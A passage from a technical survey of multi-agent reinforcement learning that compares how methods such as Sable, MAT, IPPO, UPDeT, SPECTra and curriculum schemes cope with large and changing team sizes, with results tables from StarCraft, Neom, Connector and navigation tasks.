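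Sable processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as MAT at 512 agents. It also earned slightly more reward than MAT throughout. A small margin is expected if Sable's advantage on the other tasks came from memory, which the large-team version mostly gives up. At 1,024 agents, MAT could not run because it needed more than the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. IPPO used the least memory of the three, but its reward started high and then fell during training. Sable held a steady return of about 25, which Mahjoub and colleagues equate to 40 to 50 per cent of the agents being on target.

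IPPO's decline fits the earlier noise argument. The reward in Neom is an average over the team, so with 1,024 agents one agent can change it by at most 0.002. In the points game, where a shared reward also adds up separate contributions, the noise for a team of that size is 32 times the signal. But Sable learns from the same reward as IPPO, so noise alone cannot explain the difference between the two algorithms.

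### Oryx: learning from recorded data

Oryx, from Formanek and colleagues, adapts Sable to learn from a fixed log of past play. Its decoder also outputs a Q-value for each action, and training keeps the policy close to actions that appear in the log. Oryx updates the agents in a new random order for each batch, and it uses a counterfactual baseline like COMA's to limit the noise from teammates.

Learning from recorded data creates a coordination problem that more data does not fix. Formanek and colleagues isolated it in a maze for two agents. Each agent first picks a colour, green or orange, and later has to walk to the goal of that colour, which it is shown only once. The team earns a reward of 1 if the agents pick different colours and both reach their goals. If the first agent picks green in half the successful records and orange in the other half, two agents that learn separately will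 each pick green half the time, so they will pick the same colour half the time.

| Version | Mixed data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Full Oryx | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Without memory | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Without choosing in order | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Without staying close to the log | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Matching colours would account for only half of the failures when the agents don't choose one after another. The agents also have to get round each other at a junction, which may explain the rest.

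Oryx matched or beat the best earlier results on more than 80 per cent of 65 datasets. Formanek and colleagues also recorded new datasets with up to 50 agents in Connector, a task described below, and Oryx kept its lead there.

### What these models need while acting

MAT, Sable and Oryx need every agent's observation at every step, both during and after training. They are centralised controllers, so a robot team using one would depend on constant communication, and if the link failed, the robots would have no policies of their own.

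IPPO and MAPPO agents act only on their own observations, so Sable's lead over them partly reflects the extra information it gets by pooling observations. Mahjoub and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but note that the pooled observations still do not reveal the full state, because parts of the world may be out of every agent's view. Where agents cannot communicate, the fair comparison is with a decentralised variant such as MAT-Dec, one of the 11 algorithms that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested.

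Feng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to attend and reorder*, use attention within each agent's observation, rather than across agents, to sort the listed units by relevance. The original order of the units then makes no difference, so there are fewer distinct situations to learn. They report better results than existing methods in StarCraft battles with up to hundreds of agents.

### The largest teams tested

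The table gives the largest team on which researchers have tested each family, among the studies described so far.

| Family | Method | Agents | Task | Year | Source | Result at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics with everyone's actions | MADDPG, discrete version | 1,000 | Gaussian squeeze | 2018 | Yang and colleagues | Learned nothing |
| Critic with the state only | MAPPO | 27 | StarCraft battle | 2021 | Yu and colleagues | Won 94% of games |
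| Factored values | QMIX | 27 | StarCraft battle | 2020 | Rashid and colleagues | Won 49% of games |
| Mean field | MF-Q | 1,000 | Gaussian squeeze | 2018 | Yang and colleagues | Learned good allocations |
| Mean field, recorded data | Mean-Field Diffuser | 10,000 | Ising model, battle, Gaussian squeeze | 2026 | Li and colleagues | Best in 11 of 12 comparisons |
| Neighbourhood critics | Truncated critics | 36 | Shared wireless access | 2019 | Qu and colleagues | Beat a hand-designed protocol |
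| Sparse communication | SOPS | 100 | Battle | 2026 | Deng and colleagues | Won 98% of games |
| Independent learners | IPPO | 1,024 | Neom | 2025 | Mahjoub and colleagues | Reward fell during training |
| Sequence models | MAT | 512 | Neom | 2025 | Mahjoub and colleagues | Slightly behind Sable |
| Sequence models | Sable | 1,024 | Neom | 2025 | Mahjoub and colleagues | 40–50% of agents on target |
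| Sequence models, recorded data | Oryx | 50 | Connector | 2025 | Formanek and colleagues | Ahead of earlier methods |
| Attention within each observation | SAMPO | Hundreds | StarCraft battles | 2026 | Feng and colleagues | Ahead of earlier methods |

These team sizes can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks are so different. A thousand agents in Gaussian squeeze only have to get one total right, while 27 StarCraft units have to defeat 30 enemies. QMIX's 27 agents are also the largest team in its benchmark, so the method's limit may be well above that.

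### The same task at several sizes

Tests that run several methods on one task at several sizes are more informative. Mahjoub and colleagues report four such series. In Connector, each agent must draw a path from its start to its goal on a grid and cannot cross any path already drawn. The StarCraft-like battles have varied line-ups. The table shows the average return at the end of training; higher is better.

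| Task | Agents | Sable | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 3 | −5.1 | −6.8 | −6.9 | −8.5 |
| | 5 | −12.6 | −25.4 | −22.6 | −21.8 |
| | 10 | −36.8 | −49.4 | −41.1 | −41.4 |
| Connector | 3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | 10 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| | 23 | 0.70 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Varied battles | 5 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| | 10 | 1.59 | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
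| | 20 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.53 | 1.11 |
| Large warehouse | 4 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| | 8 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

Mahjoub and colleagues report mixed results for IPPO, an independent learner, although they describe independent learning as unable to scale in performance. In Connector, the grid grows with the team, leaving each agent eight to ten cells. IPPO came second to Sable at every size there, ahead of MAPPO, whose critic has access to the whole team. In navigation with ten robots, IPPO and MAPPO were level. IPPO fell behind in the 20-unit battles, as did QMIX, which dropped from 1.70 with five units to 1.01 with 20. IPPO was also weakest in the warehouse, where rewards are rare because a robot earns one only after fetching and delivering a shelf.

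The largest team a family of methods has run with is a poor guide to its performance on other tasks, even with fewer agents. MAT ran with 512 agents in Neom but came last with 23 in Connector, although it had every agent's observation. Sable, which also chooses agents' actions one after another, did far better on the same Connector task.

The ranking of the methods in Connector is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. In a separate evaluation of the trained policies, IPPO scored 0.67 with 23 agents, although its best score at any point in training averaged 0.43. Sable still ranked first and MAT last.

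### How many agents have to coordinate

A simulation can have many more agents than need to take account of each other. In Neom, each agent observes whether its own number is correct, so it could try one value after another until it found the right one. With at most five values, the whole team would be right within five steps without any agent knowing what another was doing. The task is hard to learn because the agents share a reward, and the difficulty has little to do with coordination. An agent that picks at random is right 20 per cent of the time if the pattern has five values and 50 per cent if it has two, so Sable's 40 to 50 per cent could be well above chance or close to it.

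*Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained 10 to 500 identical agents in a model economy, with 100,000 updates per agent. Agents in such models affect each other mainly through economy-wide averages, so each agent's surroundings become steadier as more are added. The choice of learning algorithm still made a big difference. Soft actor-critic, which rewards some randomness in behaviour, did well at every size. DDPG and its refinement, TD3, did worse at every size and failed to learn stably in the large populations.

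The 1,000 buildings described earlier share an electricity limit but cannot affect each other's batteries. In the foraging test with 128 agents, only the few next to a piece of food affect whether it is collected. Connector is much harder for its size because each of its 23 paths can block any other.

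## Why a trained team cannot simply change size

A method that can train 1,024 agents together may still produce policies that fail in a team of 1,025. One reason is that a neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and the new team may need a different number. Even if the network runs without errors, it may act badly because the best way to act often depends on how many agents there are.

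### Where networks depend on team size

Suppose the cooperative navigation task grows from three robots and three landmarks to four of each. The table shows whether each part of a trained system would still work in the larger team, including some parts used only in other tasks or methods.

| Part of the system | What goes wrong in the larger team | Can the old policies run? | Can training continue? |
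|---|---|---|---|
| Observation that lists every teammate and landmark | The policy accepts 18 numbers and receives 24 | No | No |
| Agent ID with one input per agent | The fourth robot has no ID | Only on the first three robots | Not for the fourth robot |
| Separate policy for each agent | The fourth robot has no policy | Only on the first three robots | Not for the fourth robot |
| One output per possible target | No output stands for a new target | Yes, but no agent can choose the new target | Yes, with the same gap |
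| Critic that takes everyone's observations and actions | MADDPG's critic accepts 69 numbers and receives 116 | Yes | No |
| First layer of QMIX's mixing network | It has no weights for the fourth robot's value | Yes | No |

StarCraft combines several of these problems. Rashid and colleagues give each unit six general actions (four directions, stop, and a "no-op" that does nothing) plus one attack for each enemy. Moving a QMIX policy from a battle of 5 Marines against 6 to one of 10 against 11 raises both the outputs and the previous-action inputs from 12 to 17, and the ID inputs from 5 to 10. The observation also gets longer, because it has a fixed place for every ally and enemy. All the units are Marines, so the skills might well carry over, but the old network cannot accept the new inputs.

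Some of these problems have simple fixes. A fourth robot can copy robot 2's policy or use its ID. The system then runs, but two robots play the same role. This is harmless if the roles are interchangeable, but does a lot of damage if robot 2 has learned to always take the left landmark.

### Does a central critic force retraining?

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* claims that CTDE methods need retraining whenever the number of agents changes, because of the critic's input. Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara (2019) had already written in *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* that a centralised critic prevents a learned policy from generalising to a different number of agents.

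The claim holds for further training with an ordinary critic. A designer could save some work by keeping the actors and training a new critic, but the actors' first updates would depend on an untrained critic.

The claim is wrong that the critic prevents trained policies from running with a different number of agents. According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, the critic is not used when the team acts. The policies' ability to run at a new size depends on whether the actor's inputs or outputs change with N, and in that paper's test task they do not. Each building observes its own demand, its battery charge and the price of electricity, however many buildings there are. An actor trained with MAPPO or MADDPG in the seven-building district could therefore run in a district of 1,000, with each new building using a copy. Each copy would also behave as it did in the small district, because one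 building's choices do not change another's situation.

In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, the actors alone prevented the MADDPG and QMIX teams from changing size. Each actor observed the position and velocity of every teammate, so its input grew with the team. IPPO has no central critic, but it has the same problem. Its shared policy for three cooperative-navigation robots takes 21 inputs, and four robots would need 28.

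*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), an OpenAI study, is a direct counterexample. It trained teams to play hide-and-seek, using a critic that received the full state of the game, including what was hidden from the players. The policy network accepted any number of players and objects, and it ran without retraining in teams larger than any it had trained in.

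### Agents that die in mid-episode

A team can also change size while it is acting. Yang and colleagues left MADDPG out of their battle game both because agents die during play and because MADDPG failed with hundreds of agents in Gaussian squeeze.

The second reason is the stronger one. Units also die in StarCraft, yet researchers train COMA's central critic and QMIX's mixing network on those battles. Each unit keeps its place in the inputs for the whole battle. After it dies, a mask leaves it only the no-op action, and the mixing network still receives a value for it. A network built for a team's starting size is therefore always large enough if the team only loses members. A MADDPG critic with a place for each of an army's 64 agents could have handled deaths in the battle game the same way, but it would have needed a lot of computation and, judging by the Gaussian squeeze results, would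 probably have learned little.

Keeping a place for dead teammates has a drawback. Rashid and colleagues note that a StarCraft unit cannot distinguish a dead teammate from one outside its sight range, because neither appears in its observation. A unit with memory can sometimes tell which is the case, but only for teammates it has seen.

MF-Q does not need a fixed place in its input for each agent, because it averages the neighbours' actions and can leave out dead agents. But the average does not show how many neighbours are left. The mean action is the same when two of four neighbours attack as when thirty of sixty do, although the best response may be quite different.

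### What padding can and cannot do

Padding and masking also allow larger teams, up to a fixed limit. A network built for ten robots can run in any team of up to ten, but not eleven, so the designer has to know the maximum team size before training starts.

Even below the limit, a padded network may not work at a team size it has not trained in. The update to each weight in a network's first layer is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so if that input is always zero, the weight never changes. A policy that has trained only in teams of three therefore still has its random starting weights on the inputs for robots four to ten. When a fourth robot is added, its position passes through those random weights and disturbs the rest of the network's computation. Outputs that were always masked have a similar problem, because training has never corrected them.

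Agarwal and colleagues tested padding in a task where each robot must reach a different landmark. They compared a padded network, with 20 inputs to hold the positions of up to ten landmarks, with their own network, which compresses any number of landmarks into a code of fixed length. In both versions, the robots exchanged messages to learn about their teammates. Training began with three robots and moved to five, seven and then ten, aiming to pass 85 per cent success at each size before moving to the next.

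When all the robots could message each other, the padded version succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes with three robots and 96 per cent with five, but never succeeded with seven. The alternative succeeded in 98 per cent with seven and 86 per cent with ten. It learned the three-robot task in 1,100 updates, while the padded version needed 2,450. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the padded version's weaker results to its longer input and to the loss of structure when all the landmarks go into one list. Untrained weights may have contributed, but they cannot fully explain the results, because the padded version did adapt from three robots to five after 3,900 more updates.

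### When the best behaviour depends on N

Gaussian squeeze shows the second obstacle without the first. An agent can pick its number without observing anything, so a trained policy can run in a team of any size. The best total is about 445, so a hundred well-trained agents pick 4.45 on average. If newcomers copy them, 120 agents reach a total of 534 and earn 81 per cent of the best possible reward. A team of 150 earns 26 per cent, and a team of 200 earns less than 1 per cent. Every agent has to change its behaviour when the team grows, but nothing in its input indicates this.

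Agarwal and colleagues measured this effect with learned policies. They trained a team of five robots and then ran the policies, unchanged, in teams of two to eight, which was possible because their network accepts any team size. In the coverage task, each robot must reach a different landmark. In the formation task, the robots must form a regular polygon around one landmark, with a robot at each corner. In the line task, they must spread out evenly between two landmarks. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team succeeded. "Nearby" means that robots could message each other only within a distance of 1, in a square with sides of length 2.

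| Task | Messages | 2 robots | 3 | 4 | 5 (trained) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All | 89 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 83 | 65 | 41 |
| Coverage | Nearby | 84 | 92 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 74 |
| Formation | All | 1 | 9 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 21 | 1 |
| Formation | Nearby | 1 | 68 | 99 | 99 | 34 | 30 | 8 |
| Line | All | 0 | 0 | 57 | 99 | 81 | 45 | 16 |
| Line | Nearby | 0 | 16 | 76 | 99 | 45 | 16 | 8 |

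In two of the three tasks, the policies mostly fail once the team is two robots larger or smaller. Agarwal and colleagues call the success rates impressive in all three tasks, but that is fair only for coverage.

The difference probably comes from how many robots have to change what they do. In coverage, a sixth robot brings a sixth landmark, and the other five can carry on much as before. In formation, a new robot changes the correct spacing for the whole team, because neighbouring robots stand 72 degrees apart around the centre in a team of five, 60 degrees apart in a team of six and 45 degrees apart in a team of eight. The policies still worked after a small change, since formation did better than coverage with six robots when everyone could exchange messages, but they failed after a larger one. They also had trouble with smaller teams. Policies trained with five robots almost never formed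 a line with three, although three robots should be easier to organise.

The team succeeds only if every robot does, so its success rate falls faster than each robot's. If the robots succeeded or failed independently, a 98 per cent success rate for a team of five would mean that each robot succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, and 41 per cent for a team of eight would mean about 89 per cent each. In practice their failures are linked, because two robots that choose the same landmark leave another one uncovered.

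Limiting the messages raised the success rate of eight-robot teams in the coverage task from 41 to 74 per cent. One likely reason is that the limited robots had already met varied conditions in training, when each had between zero and four teammates in range at any moment. If eight robots are placed at random, each has about 3.4 teammates in range on average, which is within what the robots met in training. With unlimited messages, each robot always received messages from four teammates in training, then from seven in the larger team. In the formation task, limited messages did much worse with six robots, perhaps because a robot that cannot reach the whole team cannot work out how many corners the polygon should have.

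A team that succeeds less often after a change in size may still do better than one trained at the new size from scratch. When Agarwal and colleagues trained six robots from scratch on coverage with limited messages, the team succeeded in 5 per cent of episodes. Policies trained with five robots succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes with six, without further training. When a transferred policy does fail, a little more training is sometimes enough. Formation policies moved from five robots to seven reached 100 per cent success after 300 further updates, or about 1.2 million time steps.

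### A gentler decline in hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues found a much smoother change. In their game, hiders have to stay out of the seekers' sight in an area with movable boxes and ramps. They get time to prepare before the seekers can move, and they learn to build shelters by locking boxes in place. At each step after this preparation time, every hider earns 1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them.

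Training used one to three hiders. With four, five and six, the hiders' reward fell, but Baker and colleagues describe the decline as very gradual. Some decline would happen even if each hider played as well as before, because the whole team loses reward if even one hider is seen. If every hider independently had a 95 per cent chance of being out of sight, the average reward would be 0.71 for a team of three and 0.47 for a team of six.

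Hide-and-seek suits extra players because a fourth hider can use the same shelter as the other three without changing anyone's job, and can also help to build. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 per cent more boxes, respectively, during the preparation phase than a single hider did. In a formation task, by contrast, an extra robot has no useful place to stand until all the others have moved.

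The hide-and-seek policies also trained with several team sizes, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' policies had trained with only one before this test. The hide-and-seek agents trained for far longer too, playing 31.7 billion frames before the hiders learned to keep ramps away from the seekers. Baker and colleagues did not repeat the test with policies trained at a single size, so it is unclear how much of the gentle decline came from the varied training and how much from the game. Varying the team size does not seem to have made learning harder. In a version without walls, runs with one to three players a side went through four stages of strategy, compared with two for runs with one player a side.

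The amount of space per agent also matters. Agarwal and colleagues kept the same square for every team, so each of eight robots had only 62 per cent of the room that each of five had in training. The navigation study that went from three agents to 96 enlarged the world along with the team, so each agent could still react to a few others nearby, much as it had in training. Adding four robots to the same warehouse aisles is closer to the fixed-square test, while extending a city's traffic-light system into a new district is closer to the navigation study.

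## Networks and training schemes for teams of varying size

Networks that reuse the same weights for every agent can run on teams of different sizes, because their number of inputs and outputs is not fixed. However, the best behaviour may also depend on how many agents there are. Researchers mostly address this second problem by training on several team sizes, with less reliable results.

### One set of weights for any number of agents

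A population-invariant network applies one small encoder to every entity that an agent observes, such as a teammate, an enemy or a landmark. It then combines the resulting codes into a single code of fixed length. Suppose a robot observes the relative position (x, y) of each teammate, and the encoder computes

code = ( max(0, x + y), max(0, x − y) )

Teammate A at (1, 2) gets the code (3, 0), and teammate B at (3, 0) gets (3, 3). If teammate C joins at (2, 4), the same weights give it the code (6, 0). The table shows four ways to combine the codes. Attention also needs a relevance score for each teammate, which here is the second number in the code, so B scores 3 and A and C score 0.

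| Combined by | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (6, 3) | (12, 3) |
| Mean | (3, 1.5) | (4, 1) |
| Maximum | (3, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Attention | (3.00, 2.86) | (3.14, 2.73) |

The next layer always receives two numbers, so it needs no new weights either. But a sum grows with the team, so with thirty teammates those numbers can fall far outside the range seen in training. A mean stays in range but does not reflect the number of teammates, as in mean-field Q-learning. Attention can have the same problem because its weights add up to one. In this example, the attention output changed least when C was added, because C had a low score.

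In a graph network, each agent combines the codes of the agents linked to it, and repeating this step carries information further along the links. Agarwal and colleagues ran a network of this general kind in teams of two to eight agents.

### Order and number

Suppose X lists the entities, one per row, and P reorders the rows. A function f is permutation-invariant if f(PX) = f(X) and permutation-equivariant if f(PX) = P f(X). Swapping A and B in the table swaps their codes but leaves the sum unchanged, so the list of codes is equivariant and the sum is invariant. A StarCraft unit needs both properties, because the value of moving left should not depend on the order in which the enemies are listed, while the value of attacking an enemy should follow that enemy when the list is reordered. Park, Seong and Ko (2025) point out in *SPECTra* that a network with neither property may have to learn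 the same situation in every possible order. There are 120 orders for five entities and about 3.6 million for ten.

Population invariance concerns the number of entities, and it neither implies the other two properties nor follows from them. A recurrent network that reads the teammates one at a time accepts any number of them, but its output depends on their order. The agent network in HPN, a StarCraft method that Park and colleagues used for comparison, ignores the order of the entities but needs 64 more weights for every added agent, so a trained copy cannot be used unchanged with a larger team.

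### Policies with a varying number of targets

An actor may also need a varying number of outputs, as in StarCraft, where a unit needs a value for attacking each enemy. *UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) solves this by giving a unit one vector for itself, one for each teammate, one for each enemy and one for its memory. A transformer lets every vector take in information from the others. The network then computes the values of general actions, such as moving, from the unit's own vector and the value of attacking each enemy from that enemy's vector. It discards the teammates' vectors. If a fourth enemy joins three others, its vector passes through the same weights and produces a fourth attack value.

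UPDeT depends on this pairing. When Hu and colleagues scrambled it, so that attack values no longer matched the right enemies, UPDeT did worse than an ordinary recurrent network. A version that merged all the codes into one before computing the action values also did worse.

A fixed-size network has separate weights for each teammate, so it can learn, for example, that teammate 2 always goes left. A shared encoder cannot tell two teammates apart if their descriptions match. Adding an ID to each description would distinguish them but bring back the limit on team size.

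UPDeT's outputs also require actions aimed at a specific target. In Google Research Football, a simulated football game, a player picks a type of pass but not who receives it, so Park and colleagues had to drop the paired outputs and average over the teammates instead.

The transformer's computation grows with the square of the number of units. In a battle of 20 against 20, each unit's network compares 40 codes with each other, which takes 1,600 scores even without the memory code. SPECTra compares only the unit's own code with the rest, which takes 40 scores. Park and colleagues found that UPDeT combined with QMIX learned much worse as battles grew to 20 against 20, in a version of the StarCraft benchmark with random unit types and starting positions.

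Attention may also fail to pick out what matters. *STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) examined HiSSD, an earlier method with a one-layer, UPDeT-style transformer. HiSSD spread its attention almost evenly over all the codes, both in a battle it had trained on and in a new one, so the attention was little better than taking their mean.

Even so, these networks do not seem to do worse on a single team size. UPDeT improved VDN, QMIX and QTRAN in a battle of five Marines against six. In *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that their population-invariant network did about as well as QMIX and QPLEX when each learned one battle from scratch, and clearly better on one of the hardest battles.

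### Critics and mixing networks

Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt MADDPG's critic with attention. One encoder turns each agent's observation and action into a code, using attention over the entities in the observation, and a second attention step combines the other agents' codes. The size of each critic therefore does not depend on the number of agents, whereas Iqbal and Sha's attention critic had one encoder per agent. Each agent still has its own critic and policy, so a new agent has to start as a copy of an old one. The critic also no longer has MADDPG's separate weights for each teammate, so it can distinguish teammates only by their observations and actions.

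QMIX is tied to a fixed team size by its first mixing layer, which has one row of weights per agent. *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2020) replaces the network that produces all the rows at once with an attention network that produces one row for each agent, so the same trained weights can produce a row for an added agent. SPECTra's mixer compares the agents' codes in pairs, so ten agents get a 10 by 10 table of mixing weights. The table below gives the number of trained weights in the agent network and mixer combined for one set of StarCraft battles.

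| Agent network and mixer | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTra, own mixer | 72,900 | 72,900 | 72,900 |
| UPDeT, QMIX mixer | 80,903 | 125,863 | 244,583 |
| HPN, QMIX mixer | 144,488 | 189,768 | 309,128 |
| UPDeT, VDN sum | 43,238 | 43,238 | 43,238 |

VDN's sum accepts any number of agents but always gives each a weight of 1. An attention mixer can weight an agent by its current situation, though not by a fixed role such as "agent 2". That flexibility seems to matter, since Iqbal and colleagues found that their method did much worse with a sum than with the mixer, and that replacing attention with a mean also hurt performance.

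A flexible mixer is necessary only when training continues at the new size or covers several sizes at once.

### Growing the team during training

Evolutionary Population Curriculum (EPC), the training scheme from Long and colleagues, starts with a small team and repeatedly doubles it. The simplest way to do this is to copy every agent, train the larger team and copy again. EPC adds selection, because the agents that do best in a small team may not be the ones that adapt best to a large one.

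In *Food Collection*, a version of cooperative navigation with a bounded reward, EPC first trains three separate teams of three. It then pairs each team with every other team and with a copy of itself, which gives six teams of six. All six train further, and the best three go on to the next doubling. If there are two kinds of agent, EPC pairs the sets within each kind and then tries every combination across the two kinds, so two sets of each kind give three pairings per kind and 3 × 3 = 9 games. The table shows the percentage of food locations that the agents covered.

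| Agents | MADDPG | Attention networks, trained from scratch | Doubling only | EPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 72.3 |
| 6 | 19.8 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 66.2 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 42.4 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| 24 | 9.5 | 26.9 | 55.6 | 56.8 |

The network accounts for part of the gain and growing the team for another part. Selection added almost nothing to coverage in the larger teams. It did raise the reward with 24 agents from 50.0 to 59.5, probably through fewer collisions, which cost the whole team points. Selection was also expensive. Doubling alone took 110,000 episodes, while EPC's parallel teams played about 510,000 between them. (They can train at the same time, so EPC need not take much longer.)

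Selection helped more in a battle between two teams of 16 that compete for resources. Against opponents trained with EPC, EPC agents scored 189.7, agents trained with doubling alone scored 109.4, and attention networks trained from scratch scored 28.8.

DyMA-CL, another curriculum method from 2020, also grows the team in stages and uses a graph network. Park and colleagues report that, in the DyMA-CL work, even independent Q-learning and VDN learned more efficiently this way than from scratch. They trained SPECTra with a very simple curriculum, spending 30 per cent of training on five-against-five battles and the rest at the target size. SPECTra learned better this way than with the same budget spent entirely at the target size.

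### Mixing team sizes and tasks

A curriculum ends with one team size, but training can instead vary the size throughout, as in the hide-and-seek study, which used one to three hiders. Iqbal and colleagues trained on StarCraft battles with three to eight units a side and varying unit types. Their method, REFIL, also teaches each unit that it can often ignore part of the battle.

For each episode, REFIL randomly splits all entities into two groups. Each of the N units produces two extra values, one based only on the entities in its own group and one based only on those in the other group. The mixer combines these 2N values into an estimate of the team's value, and training adds the error of that estimate to QMIX's usual error. If two units fight in a corner, a random split will sometimes isolate that fight, so what the network learns about it can carry over to battles where the rest of the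 field looks different. The units do not use the groups when they act.

REFIL beat the same attention-based QMIX without random groups in all three sets of battles. Training on the random groups alone taught the units nothing useful. The effect of randomness was clearer in a simpler game with eight agents, where each agent had to gather with its own team and could safely ignore the other team. Splitting the agents by their true teams barely helped, random splits helped much more, and random splits within the true teams did best. The StarCraft teams had between three and eight units, so these results cover learning within that range of sizes, not beyond it.

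Qin and colleagues trained one policy, MATTAR, on three or four battles, with a separate code for each battle as an input. For a new battle, MATTAR keeps the policy's weights fixed and uses 50,000 steps to find the mixture of old codes that best predicts how the battle unfolds. After training with 5 to 10 Marines, it won 94 per cent of battles with three a side and 99 per cent with four.

The battle code may matter less than Qin and colleagues suggest. Their evidence is that replacing the code with zeros cut the win rate with three Stalkers and four Zealots from 99 to 20 per cent. But the policy had never trained with a code of zeros, and the same change cut its win rate from 100 to 15 per cent even on a battle it had trained on. The test therefore shows mainly that the network performs badly on unfamiliar input.

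STAIRS-Former, from March 2026, trains on recorded play from several battles at once and then controls teams of other sizes with no further training. Its transformer has more layers than HiSSD's and two memory codes, one updated at every step and one less often. During training, token dropout hides random teammates and enemies from the network to vary the number of entities in its input.

Across all battles and grades of recorded data, STAIRS-Former won 77.9 per cent of games on battles it had trained on and 64.0 per cent on new ones, while HiSSD won 64.8 and 54.7 per cent. Removing token dropout lowered STAIRS-Former's win rate by only 1.9 points on the old battles and 2.2 on the new ones, so the dropout does not seem to help specifically with new team sizes. Because it works by hiding entities, it can also imitate smaller battles but not larger ones.

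### Beyond the largest training team

The table shows how far STAIRS-Former and MATTAR went beyond the team sizes they trained on. Both sides have the same units in every battle shown. "Expert" records come from well-trained QMIX teams, and "medium" records come from QMIX teams that won roughly half as often.

| Method and records | Team sizes in training | Win rate, largest training team | Larger team | Win rate there |
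|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS-Former, expert, Marines | 3, 5, 10 | 99.4% | 12 | 98.1% |
| STAIRS-Former, medium, Marines | 3, 5, 10 | 94.4% | 12 | 65.6% |
| STAIRS-Former, expert, Stalkers and Zealots | 5, 6, 8 | 87.5% | 10 | 59.4% |
| STAIRS-Former, medium, Stalkers and Zealots | 5, 6, 8 | 52.5% | 10 | 11.9% |
| MATTAR, Stalkers and Zealots | 5, 8 | 100% | 11 | 73% |

The policies kept between 23 and 99 per cent of their win rate in teams only 20 to 38 per cent larger. Some of the loss comes from team make-up rather than size. The ten-unit team in the table has four Stalkers, and no training team had more than three. Trained on expert records, STAIRS-Former won 58.1 per cent of games with four Stalkers and four Zealots, a team of eight that is within the trained size range. Adding two Zealots to that team did not lower the win rate.

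Policies can also do badly at team sizes inside the range they were trained on. In a harder set of battles, Jeon and colleagues trained STAIRS-Former on expert records of 3 Marines against 3, 5 against 6 and 9 against 10. It then won 99.4 per cent of games with 12 against 12, which is outside that range, but only 25.0 per cent with 7 against 8 and 35.6 per cent with 8 against 9, which are inside it. HiSSD won more of the games at those two sizes, 43.1 and 49.4 per cent. With 13 against 15, neither method won more than 3 per cent.

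Win rates often depend more on how badly the enemy outnumbers the team than on the team's size. For example, MATTAR controlled twelve units of three types and won 93 per cent of games against 14 enemies, a battle it had trained on. It won 24 per cent against 15 enemies and 2 per cent against 16.

The other studies provide less evidence about larger teams. Long and colleagues doubled their largest teams by copying the agents, reaching 48 in *Food Collection*, and EPC agents outperformed those trained with the other methods. But they scored the methods relative to each other, so the result does not show how much performance each method lost. Hu and colleagues describe UPDeT's performance before further training as strong, but they tested only transfers between teams of three, five and seven Marines. SPECTra's move from five to ten units a side tested how well earlier training prepares a team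 for further training.

These steps are much smaller than the jump from three agents to 96 in the navigation study, but there the environment grew with the team. Adding units to a StarCraft battle puts more of them within each other's reach, so the whole team has to fight differently.

### Does fine-tuning cost less than starting again?

If a small team has already been trained, continuing its training usually takes far fewer steps than starting again. Hu and colleagues report that continuing UPDeT's training took at least ten times fewer steps than training a recurrent network whose first and last layers had to start afresh, and a hundred times fewer than training UPDeT from scratch. However, these were even battles of three to seven Marines, among the easiest in the benchmark.

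Qin and colleagues also tested harder battles, including one of 10 Marines against 12. MATTAR won about 86 per cent of those games after two million steps of fine-tuning, while training from scratch for the same number of steps reached about 40 per cent. With 12 mixed units against 16, MATTAR won around 35 per cent after 800,000 steps, by which point training from scratch had not won a game. Training from scratch did learn that battle later, so fine-tuning mainly saved time. Fine-tuning helped more when three Stalkers and five Zealots faced three Stalkers and seven Zealots, a battle that training from scratch could not solve.

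These comparisons leave out the training of the original team, which matters if nobody has trained one yet, but the curriculum experiments include it. In Long and colleagues' *Food Collection* experiment, a team grown from 3 agents to 24 by repeated doubling covered 55.6 per cent of the food locations, while a team of 24 trained from scratch for at least as many episodes in total covered 26.9 per cent. SPECTra's curriculum also used the same total amount of training as starting at full size. Starting small therefore seems worthwhile even when only the large team is needed, at least in tasks where the small team's skills still apply.

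How well a policy transfers to a new team can depend a lot on the team it was trained with. Qin and colleagues trained UPDeT separately on three battles with Stalkers and Zealots, then ran each policy, unchanged, with three Stalkers and four Zealots. The best of the three policies won 98 per cent of games, but the average was 57 per cent.

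## Training teams whose members differ

The networks in the previous section can take on extra agents because all agents share one set of weights. Sharing weights becomes a drawback when agents have to behave differently. A drone and a ground robot may not accept the same commands, and even identical robots may need to do different jobs. Remedies range from giving the shared network a few extra inputs to training a separate network for each agent.

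### How agents can differ

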